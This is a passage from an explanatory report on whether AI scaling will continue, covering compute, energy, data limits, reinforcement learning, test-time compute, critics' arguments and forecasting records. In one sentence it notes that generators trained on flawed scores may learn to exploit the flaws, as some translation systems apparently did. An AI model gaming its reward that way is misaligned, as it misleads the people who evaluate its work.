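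Data centres that already exist allow at least one more large step. The biggest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training achieves 40% of that. Nine months (2.4 × 10⁷ seconds) then give

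1,500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations

This is nearly 30 times Grok 4's total, or about two years of growth at the past rate.

Further growth depends on chip supply, which is growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. A leading developer can outpace that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. But at that rate, a developer with one eighth of the capacity would need all of it in a little over three years if its needs grew fivefold a year.

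### Money, electricity and parts

A dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, but training costs still rise about 3.5-fold a year. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists a projection that the most expensive runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept rising at the same rate from $1 billion in 2027, a run in 2030 would cost about $43 billion ($1 billion × 3.5³).

Total spending is growing much more slowly than that. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency (IEA) expected it to rise another 75% in 2026, and by October Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $740 billion. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the agency's November outlook, gives $565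 billion for worldwide data-centre investment in 2025 and a total of about $4 trillion by 2030. If the $4 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, it averages $800 billion a year, only about 40% above the 2025 level. Training costs can't keep rising 3.5-fold a year for long within a budget like that. The IEA adds that companies can no longer pay for all this out of their own funds, so construction now depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

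The same November outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The IEA's earlier report projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, or about 3% of world demand, so the world as a whole can probably generate enough.

Local grids are a harder problem. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Great Britain's peak demand. In some major markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the area's current peak demand, though many of them will never be built. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, but that total includes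 wind farms, solar parks and batteries as well as data centres. Some American developers are building gas plants on site instead. To be reliable, these plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, and gas turbines are in short supply.

Chip production has bottlenecks too. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor, and manufacturers join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Output is still growing quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, which are AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

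In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI assessed the combined limits of power, chips, data and communication delays, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute. They estimated what the industry could build and left open whether anyone would pay for it.

Most end-to-end perception models that compete with pipelines need far less compute than frontier models, as Chen and colleagues' forecast for the vision encoder suggests. Specialised vision and speech models would therefore still have plenty of room to grow if scaling slowed at the frontier. They are more likely to run short of suitable data than of compute.

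### How much text is left

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The estimate already allows for discarding poor text and training on the rest several times, so one can't raise it by assuming more passes.

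The largest disclosed training sets are still well below this. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. If training sets doubled every year, they would reach about 300 trillion in 2028. But Alibaba had already gone beyond ordinary web pages, using one model to read text out of PDF files and others to write new material on mathematics and programming.

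Less of the existing text is also open to collection. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that website owners had, within a single year, closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and over 28% of the text from its most important sources. Yang Hongxia, a Hong Kong Polytechnic University professor who also founded an AI company, says in 凤凰网's *杨红霞：为什么“AI大力出奇迹”失效？* (2026) that scaling laws still hold but that the public data crawlers can reach has run out. She proposes merging thousands of specialist models, each trained on private data. The disclosed training sets suggest that good new text is getting harder to find, but they don't show that the supply is completely gone.

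### Pictures, video and sound

Pictures are plentiful, but few come with good descriptions. LAION-5B, a public collection from 2022, has 5.85 billion images with captions, and Meta chose DINOv3's training images from a pool of about 17 billion. Chickering and colleagues' scaling law implies that a 200-billion-parameter generator would need about 39 billion pictures, more than either collection holds. Web captions are often only a file name or a product code. In 2023, OpenAI trained a model to write detailed captions and used them for 95% of DALL·E 3's training examples, which made the generator follow prompts better.

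Video is the data source furthest from running out. Google has said that people upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a video model it released in 2025, on about a million hours, equal to less than 0.4% of one year's uploads. Copyright, access restrictions and the cost of processing video are much more likely to limit developers than a shortage of video. However, much video shows similar things, so the number of hours overstates how much a model can learn from it.

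The shortage of audio data varies by language. Google collected 12 million hours of untranscribed speech in over 300 languages for a 2023 recogniser, but transcribed speech is much rarer, and most of it is in a few languages. More transcribed speech would probably improve recognition most in languages other than English, as it did with Whisper.

Some perception tasks need measurements that nobody uploads, such as the exact distance to every pixel. There the supply of ordinary photographs hardly matters.

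### What happens when a model reads the same data again

Developers who run short of data can train on it more than once. The basic scaling law treats every token as new, so it can't predict what this achieves. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured it in 2023 with about 400 training runs, using up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. They described repeated text as worth a smaller amount of new text:

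D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

U is the number of different tokens, r is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Early repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, and later ones are worth less and less. D′ can't exceed about 16.4 times U, however long training continues.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens. In Muennighoff's fit, the part of the loss due to limited data is 1,488 / D′^0.353, which gives:

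| Passes | Tokens read | Worth in new tokens | Loss from limited data | The same if every token were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Four passes over the data reduce quality very little. Going from 16 passes to 100 takes over six times the compute and lowers the loss by only 0.012.

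Muennighoff's formula levels off but never gets worse. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose one in which a model can be too large for its data. They add three sources of difficulty:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of examples read including repeats, and D is the number of different examples. The first term falls as the model grows and the second as training continues. The third represents overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. It rises with model size, and only more varied data can reduce it. The predicted loss is

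L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

where E is the error floor and L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For guessing one of ten digits, L₀ = ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

With unlimited training, the second term disappears and the best model size is the one at which the other two balance. Setting the slope to zero gives

best N ∝ D^(δ/(α+γ))

A model larger than the best size for its dataset does worse, even with unlimited compute. On 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others by withholding the runs with the most compute or the most data and predicting their losses. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. Their experiments used small models. They also measured the best loss reached at any point in training, so a developer who trains past that point will do worse than the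 formula predicts.

According to the formula, the best plan depends on the price of data. If data is free, the familiar plan of growing the model and the dataset together is best. As data becomes more expensive, it is better to collect less of it and train on it more often.

Both formulas describe a particular training method, and better methods get more from the same data, so design becomes more valuable when data is scarce. Konwoo Kim and colleagues showed in 2025 that much stronger penalties on large parameters, combined with averaging several models, could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. Diffusion models tolerate repeated data well because each pass mixes an example with different noise. In 2025 Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found that text diffusion models could train on the same data for up to about 100 passes and benefit nearly as much as from new data, compared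 with about four passes for ordinary language models.

### Synthetic data and simulation

Models can also write training data for other models. In its report on Kimi K2, a 2025 language model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training on the same factual text ten times with training on ten reworded versions once each. Accuracy on short factual questions was 23.8% with the repeated text and 28.9% with the reworded versions. The reworded versions contained no new facts, so the gain came from learning the existing ones better.

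Training on generated data alone is risky. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output, rare cases disappear first and the output then becomes less varied. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline stops if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it.

Some of the best evidence that synthetic labels work comes from perception. For the third version of its large Whisper model, OpenAI used 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the web and 4 million hours that the previous version had transcribed. The company reported 10% to 20% fewer errors than before, though the new model also trained for longer. Generated images have been less useful as a replacement for photographs. Lijie Fan and colleagues found in 2023 that image classifiers improved more slowly with generated images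 than with real ones, largely because the generator produced poor images of some categories.

Simulation can supply measurements that cameras can't, such as the exact distance to every surface in a scene, including single hairs and thin wires. Depth Anything V2 (2024) trained a large model on 595,000 computer-generated images, used it to label 62 million real photographs, and trained smaller models on those labels. The real photographs mattered because rendered scenes look too clean and cover too few kinds of places. Vision Banana's depth training and Apple's driving planner used only simulated data. Graphics engines are thus a source of training data for the generative models that may replace them as products.

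### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to score answers, but no worked solutions. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a competition mathematics exam. Later that year, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training, the initial phase of learning to predict text. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

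The gains don't follow the same kind of curve as pre-training. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question in 2025 and fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Most changes to the training method only made the model approach its ceiling faster, but a few raised the ceiling. More compute therefore can't make up for a training method with a low ceiling.

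### More compute for each answer

A finished model can also improve its answers by reasoning for longer or trying several times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 tries succeeds is about 95%. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested the effect of repeated tries on real software faults in 2024, and the share fixed rose from 15.9% with one try per fault to 56% with 250.

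The extra tries help only if something can pick out a correct answer. Software tests can do this for code, and proof checkers can do it for mathematics. Without such a check, Brown's team chose answers by majority vote or with a model that scored them. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred tries, even though correct answers kept turning up.

This matters for perception and generation because few of their results can be checked automatically without a reference answer from a person. No program can tell whether a transcript of an unclear recording is right, or whether a translation has the proper tone. One exception is 3D reconstruction, where bundle adjustment can check the result against the photographs. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon far more with mathematics than with vision, which also fits this pattern.

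Developers can build partial checks of a generator's output. In 2025 Jie Liu and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards for drawing the requested objects, colours and positions. Its GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering text rose from 59% to 92%. Other models can check object counts and rendered text fairly well. Beauty and physical plausibility are much harder to score, and a generator trained to maximise a flawed score may learn to exploit the flaws, as some translation systems at WMT seem to have done.

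Generating longer answers also uses chips and power that could go to training. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but that reasoning, generating video and running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

### Do larger pre-training runs still pay?

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a useful test of scaling because the company presented it mainly as a larger pre-trained model. By OpenAI's own figures, it answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, it scored 74.4%, up from GPT-4o's 69.1% but below the 78.2% that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored. GPT-4.5 cost developers at least 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer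 service within months. Larger-scale pre-training still improved results, but reasoning was better value at that price.

Later reports are more favourable to pre-training. Alibaba doubled its training data from 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, and found that the new 32-billion-parameter base model performed about as well as the old one with 72 billion. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pre-training and later training and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Neither case isolates the effect of scale, because both companies also changed their data and methods.

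DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model is more telling because the company was explaining a weakness. DeepSeek had spent an amount equal to more than a tenth of its pre-training cost on reinforcement learning, and the model matched leading models on many reasoning tests. But it had less world knowledge than the best closed models. DeepSeek attributed this gap to using less training compute and planned to close it with a larger pre-training run.

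## How good are the arguments for and against, and how have past forecasts fared?

The forecast that end-to-end models will keep winning rests mainly on an induction from their past wins:

1. In many domains, general methods based on learning and search overtook methods that people had designed for the domain.
2. Compute keeps getting cheaper, which strengthens general methods most.
3. Nothing important separates the domains where designed methods still lead from those where they lost.
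4. So general methods will win in the remaining domains too.

### Testing the premises

The list of past wins is selective, as Sutton's own was, because fields where designed methods survive rarely get counted.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success, after s successes in n trials, as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Applied here, it shows how much the estimate depends on how past cases are counted, though none of the results is a serious forecast. Image labelling, object detection, speech recognition, translation, text analysis and speech synthesis make six wins out of six, which gives 7/8. Adding precise 3D reconstruction and video playback on phones as two losses so far gives 7/10. But the rule assumes independent trials, and most of the six wins relied on much the same graphics processors, training methods and, later, transformers. Counting those six wins as a single event,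 and leaving out the losses, gives 2/3.

The word "general" is also somewhat circular. Convolution counted as the general method when it replaced SIFT, but as a hand-designed assumption when the Vision Transformer dropped it. If people call whichever method wins "general", the claim that general methods win can't be false.

In many of the comparisons, the winner also had more data. This weakens the evidence that its design is better, but it matters less for predicting which design will win, because the ability to use more data is a large part of the case for general methods. However, we can infer little from the record about tasks where the extra data does not exist.

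Compute is getting cheaper, but much more slowly than training runs have grown. At recent rates, the chip performance a dollar buys would grow about 54-fold in ten years, while the compute used in a leading training run would grow almost ten-million-fold. Falling prices alone therefore can't sustain that growth in training compute, though they may be enough for speech recognisers and depth estimators, which need far less compute to begin with.

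The weakest premise is that the remaining domains are like those where end-to-end models have already won. Bundle adjustment relies on a known law of optics, a phone has to decode video on very little power, and people rarely upload recordings of touch. These are specific reasons to expect designed methods to last longer there, and they are stronger than any that supported the older speech and vision pipelines. The premise is most plausible for tasks that use ordinary pictures, sound and text, because new tasks of this kind can use the same data as the old ones.

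It is much less plausible for general intelligence. In a 2022 letter on scaling, the psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept meaningless, because a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. On his view there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so successes in speech and vision don't add up to a general ability. Pinker also doubted that each larger GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders. He remarked that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, but within a year or so people were using its successors for such tasks.

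Sceptics also argue from past trends. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), Gary Marcus repeats his 2022 comparison between scaling laws and Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then slowed. He also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, making the same comparison in late 2024. The analogy is sound but limited, because it doesn't indicate when scaling will slow, and a bet against Moore's law in 1975 would have taken about thirty years to prove right.

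### Marcus's three failure modes

In late 2022, Marcus described three ways scaling might fail and wrote that any one of them would require a new paradigm. Enough time has passed to check whether scaling has failed in any of these ways.

Marcus thought there might not be enough data. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had just published a proof suggesting that language models would need an infeasible amount of text to learn meaning, though Marcus granted that it made too many assumptions to be conclusive. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens earlier that year, and by 2025 Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Today's models handle meaning far better than any available when Marcus wrote. He was partly right about the constraint, because new text of good quality is getting scarce, but this has changed what developers do without stopping progress.

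Marcus also thought there might not be enough compute. He cited an estimate from a manuscript by Miguel Solano, which he was helping to write, that scaling up to solve BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. That is about 1,000 terawatt-hours, roughly twice what the world's data centres now use in a year. By early 2025, leading models were doing so well on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 of the harder tasks, that researchers at Google DeepMind built a more difficult replacement. The estimate was far too high, though the more general worry about cost has held up better.

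Marcus's most vivid example was a task on which scaling seemed not to help. Laura Ruis and colleagues had tested whether models understand implied answers. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the model has to decide whether the reply means yes or no. The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus wrote that levelling off at about 80% on even one important task of this kind might be "game over for scaling".

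Scores did not level off. When Ruis and colleagues updated their study in 2023, GPT-4 scored about 86% when it reasoned step by step. That matched the average person, so we can't learn much from the test about the models of late 2026. But Ruis and colleagues also found that the kind of fine-tuning mattered a great deal, because models trained to follow instructions written for individual examples did far better than other models, including large ones. So Marcus was wrong that the task would resist progress, but may have been right that size alone would not solve it.

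### What Marcus argues now

In a May post on X, Marcus (2026) wrote that people misremember his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He says it argued that scaling pure language models would not produce general intelligence and that developers would have to add symbolic tools, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, and that it was never about AI's upper limits. He believes events have proved him right. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes the academic case for combining neural networks with symbols.

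Marcus's main evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After its source code leaked, he pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a central file of 3,167 lines, with 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 deep. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, and that scaling has nothing to do with it.

The number of lines in the program around a model doesn't tell us how much they contribute. A better way to find out is to keep that program fixed and change the model. SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, provides a fairly good test of this kind by running many models in the same bare program of about 100 lines, which does little more than pass commands to a computer. GPT-4o, from 2024, fixed about 22% of the faults, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, fixed about 74%. Most of that gain has to come from the model, but the models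 differ in training as well as size, so it can't all be credited to scale.

A defender of Marcus could answer that even the bare program gives the model a computer, which is a symbolic tool. That is true, but it makes the claim quite weak, since few people who believed in scaling thought that a language model should never be allowed to run code. The dispute in 2022 seemed to be about whether networks need symbolic machinery or built-in cognitive models to understand the world, and a general network that learns to use ordinary software is rather different. But Marcus did write as early as 2018 that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many, so he did not just invent the milder position after the fact.

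Marcus's case has some support in perception. On Zhang and colleagues' visual puzzles, models did far better when they could write and run code. Marcus also argued in early 2025 that longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data. That fits the later exam in which more reasoning barely improved Gemini 4 Carbon's vision.

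The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Marcus's scepticism. After OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or could be a clever use of synthetic data and the proof checker Lean with no wider application. OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell which. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Marcus called this "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, which a general intelligence would not have required.

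In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) has no patience with this type of response, or with sceptics in general who name a feat that would change their minds and then, when AI achieves it, name another. His complaint doesn't apply to Marcus's central prediction. Marcus said in advance that scaling pure language models would not reach general intelligence, and an AI producing a proof does not refute that. He has been less accurate about particular feats. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the rapid progress AI has since made in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

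Much of Marcus's recent argument has been about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a reported cost of $10 billion for developing the Claude 5.5 models and falling share prices at companies such as Nvidia and Oracle. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. A crash could stop training runs from getting larger, but it would not show that larger runs had stopped producing better models.

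### Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun

In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* (December 2025), Marcus counted Sutton among the major figures who had come to doubt the current approach. Sutton does doubt it, but for nearly the opposite reasons to Marcus's. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people have written, have no real goals, and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience and contain less human knowledge to overtake them, and regards this as another instance of the bitter lesson. So Sutton disputes the claim that scaling language models is enough for general intelligence, but his position doesn't favour hand-designed perception.

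Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He thinks that models generalise far worse than people do. *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of notes on the interview, condenses his view to "the age of scaling is over", which is easy to misread as a forecast that progress will stall. Within days, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

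Yann LeCun mocked Marcus in 2022 for saying that deep learning was hitting a wall. By March 2025 he was saying that scaling language models alone would never produce human-level AI, and late that year he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. His preferred design hides part of a video and trains a network to predict a learned description of the missing part rather than its pixels, because he considers most pixel detail unpredictable and irrelevant.

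LeCun therefore also disputes the claim that models built to generate pictures will be the best at understanding them. The evidence is mixed. Iris-Z, an adapted image generator, now leads in estimating depth from a photograph. DINOv3, which learned by matching representations of images and not by generating them, equals or beats specialized models at object detection. But both sides use large networks that learn nearly everything from data, and neither proposes a return to hand-designed features such as SIFT.

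Brooks and Rogers object mostly to how people tell the history, which they think leaves out human design and knowledge. A reader could agree with every critic named here and still expect the next speech recogniser to be a larger end-to-end model.

### What researchers said when asked

A spring 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues suggests that scaling maximalism was a minority view among specialists in natural language processing, though Marcus called it "extremely popular" that year. Of the 480 researchers who answered, 327 had published at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who had. Only 17% agreed, even weakly, that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in language processing. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues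 would agree.

About half of respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important applications. This is the closest any large survey has come to asking about pipelines directly. Translation and question answering have since moved further away from explicit syntax, which counts against their view, but the view is very hard to refute because it covers only "some" important applications.

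In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. This doesn't mean that they expected progress to stop, though the figure is sometimes quoted that way. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reasoning training, which had appeared only months earlier.

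The most recent expert statement is the AI100 report of 10 November 2026, the third in a Stanford series published every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) says the report was written by a panel of 12, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and including Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021, but says that limits on data and compute are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and towards the compute a model uses while answering. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all 12 findings.

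Constantin's headline overstates the finding. The panel is partly describing a change in where scaling happens, since using more compute per answer is also scaling. The panel did not poll anyone. It expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the pace holds.

### How the forecasts did

Most forecasters have recently underestimated progress in general AI capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters (people with the best record on geopolitical questions), AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

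| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

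Todd's two forecasts in the table were already more bullish than most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and Alpöge's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Similarly, *Hurtling through 2026*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that its author's January forecast for software tasks looked too conservative by early March.

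One-year forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with year-end results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7%. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. They missed badly only on Cybench, a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

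Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. On that scale, FrontierMath's rise looks less like a sudden break:

odds = score / (100 − score)

The odds rose from 0.02 (2%) in late 2024 to 0.67 (40%) a year later, an increase of about 33 times. They then rose about 23 times, to 15.7 (94%). The second increase took less time, so progress sped up, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest.

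None of these forecasts was about perception or generation, where the record is more mixed. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles in the first nine months of 2026, a distance that a million cars would cover by driving about two miles each.

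The most successful forecast was about image generation. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that within three years a model would be able to draw scenes with several linked details, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Generators at the time kept drawing the key with the wrong figure, and critics took such mistakes as a sign that image models could not grasp how the parts of a sentence fit together. Alexander declared victory far too early, withdrew the claim, and then won in 2025 with pictures from GPT-4o.

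Forecasts about perception seem to have been wrong mainly when they predicted changes to jobs and services rather than a model's performance on a defined task. Radiologists do more than read scans, and a driverless taxi has to be safe even in the hardest conditions it meets.

### Whether a good forecast shows that scale is the cause

Alexander expected the mistakes to disappear as models grew, and they did. But GPT-4o generates pictures differently from the diffusion models of 2022, and its developers trained it on different data with better captions. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for his forecast than for his explanation that growth in the models would fix the mistakes.

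A benchmark forecast that extends a trend over time will be right if the trend continues, whatever drives it. Compute, data and methods have all improved together, so a correct forecast generally doesn't show which of them caused the gains. In 2025, Todd named four drivers: pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the software around agents. All four are still working, as he says, but the success of his forecast doesn't show how much each contributed.

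Progress that beats forecasts is not clearly evidence for scaling. On Epoch AI's index, the best model's yearly gain more than doubled once reasoning models appeared, while total training compute kept growing at about its old rate. A new training method is a more plausible explanation for the change than scale, though it also turned extra compute into better results.

Small recent models that beat large older ones give a more direct check. Philipp Dubach, summarising work by Sara Hooker, notes that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. The comparison is often used to show that size no longer matters. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, Llama 3 took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, on 3.5 trillion. Llama 3 therefore had about a 22nd of the parameters, four times the data and a fifth of the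 compute. A better balance between size and data can't explain its better performance, because Falcon's roughly 19 tokens per parameter were close to the 20 that Chinchilla used, while Llama 3 had nearly 1,900. Llama 3 must therefore have had better data or better methods.

To show that scale is the cause, a forecaster has to change scale and hold everything else fixed. Shukor and colleagues did this when they predicted the loss of their 8-billion-parameter models from smaller ones trained in the same way. The best forecast of this sort comparing designs is Chen and colleagues' prediction that models without a vision encoder will catch up with those that have one at about 6 × 10²¹ operations. The prediction is specific enough that a training run of ordinary size could prove it wrong.
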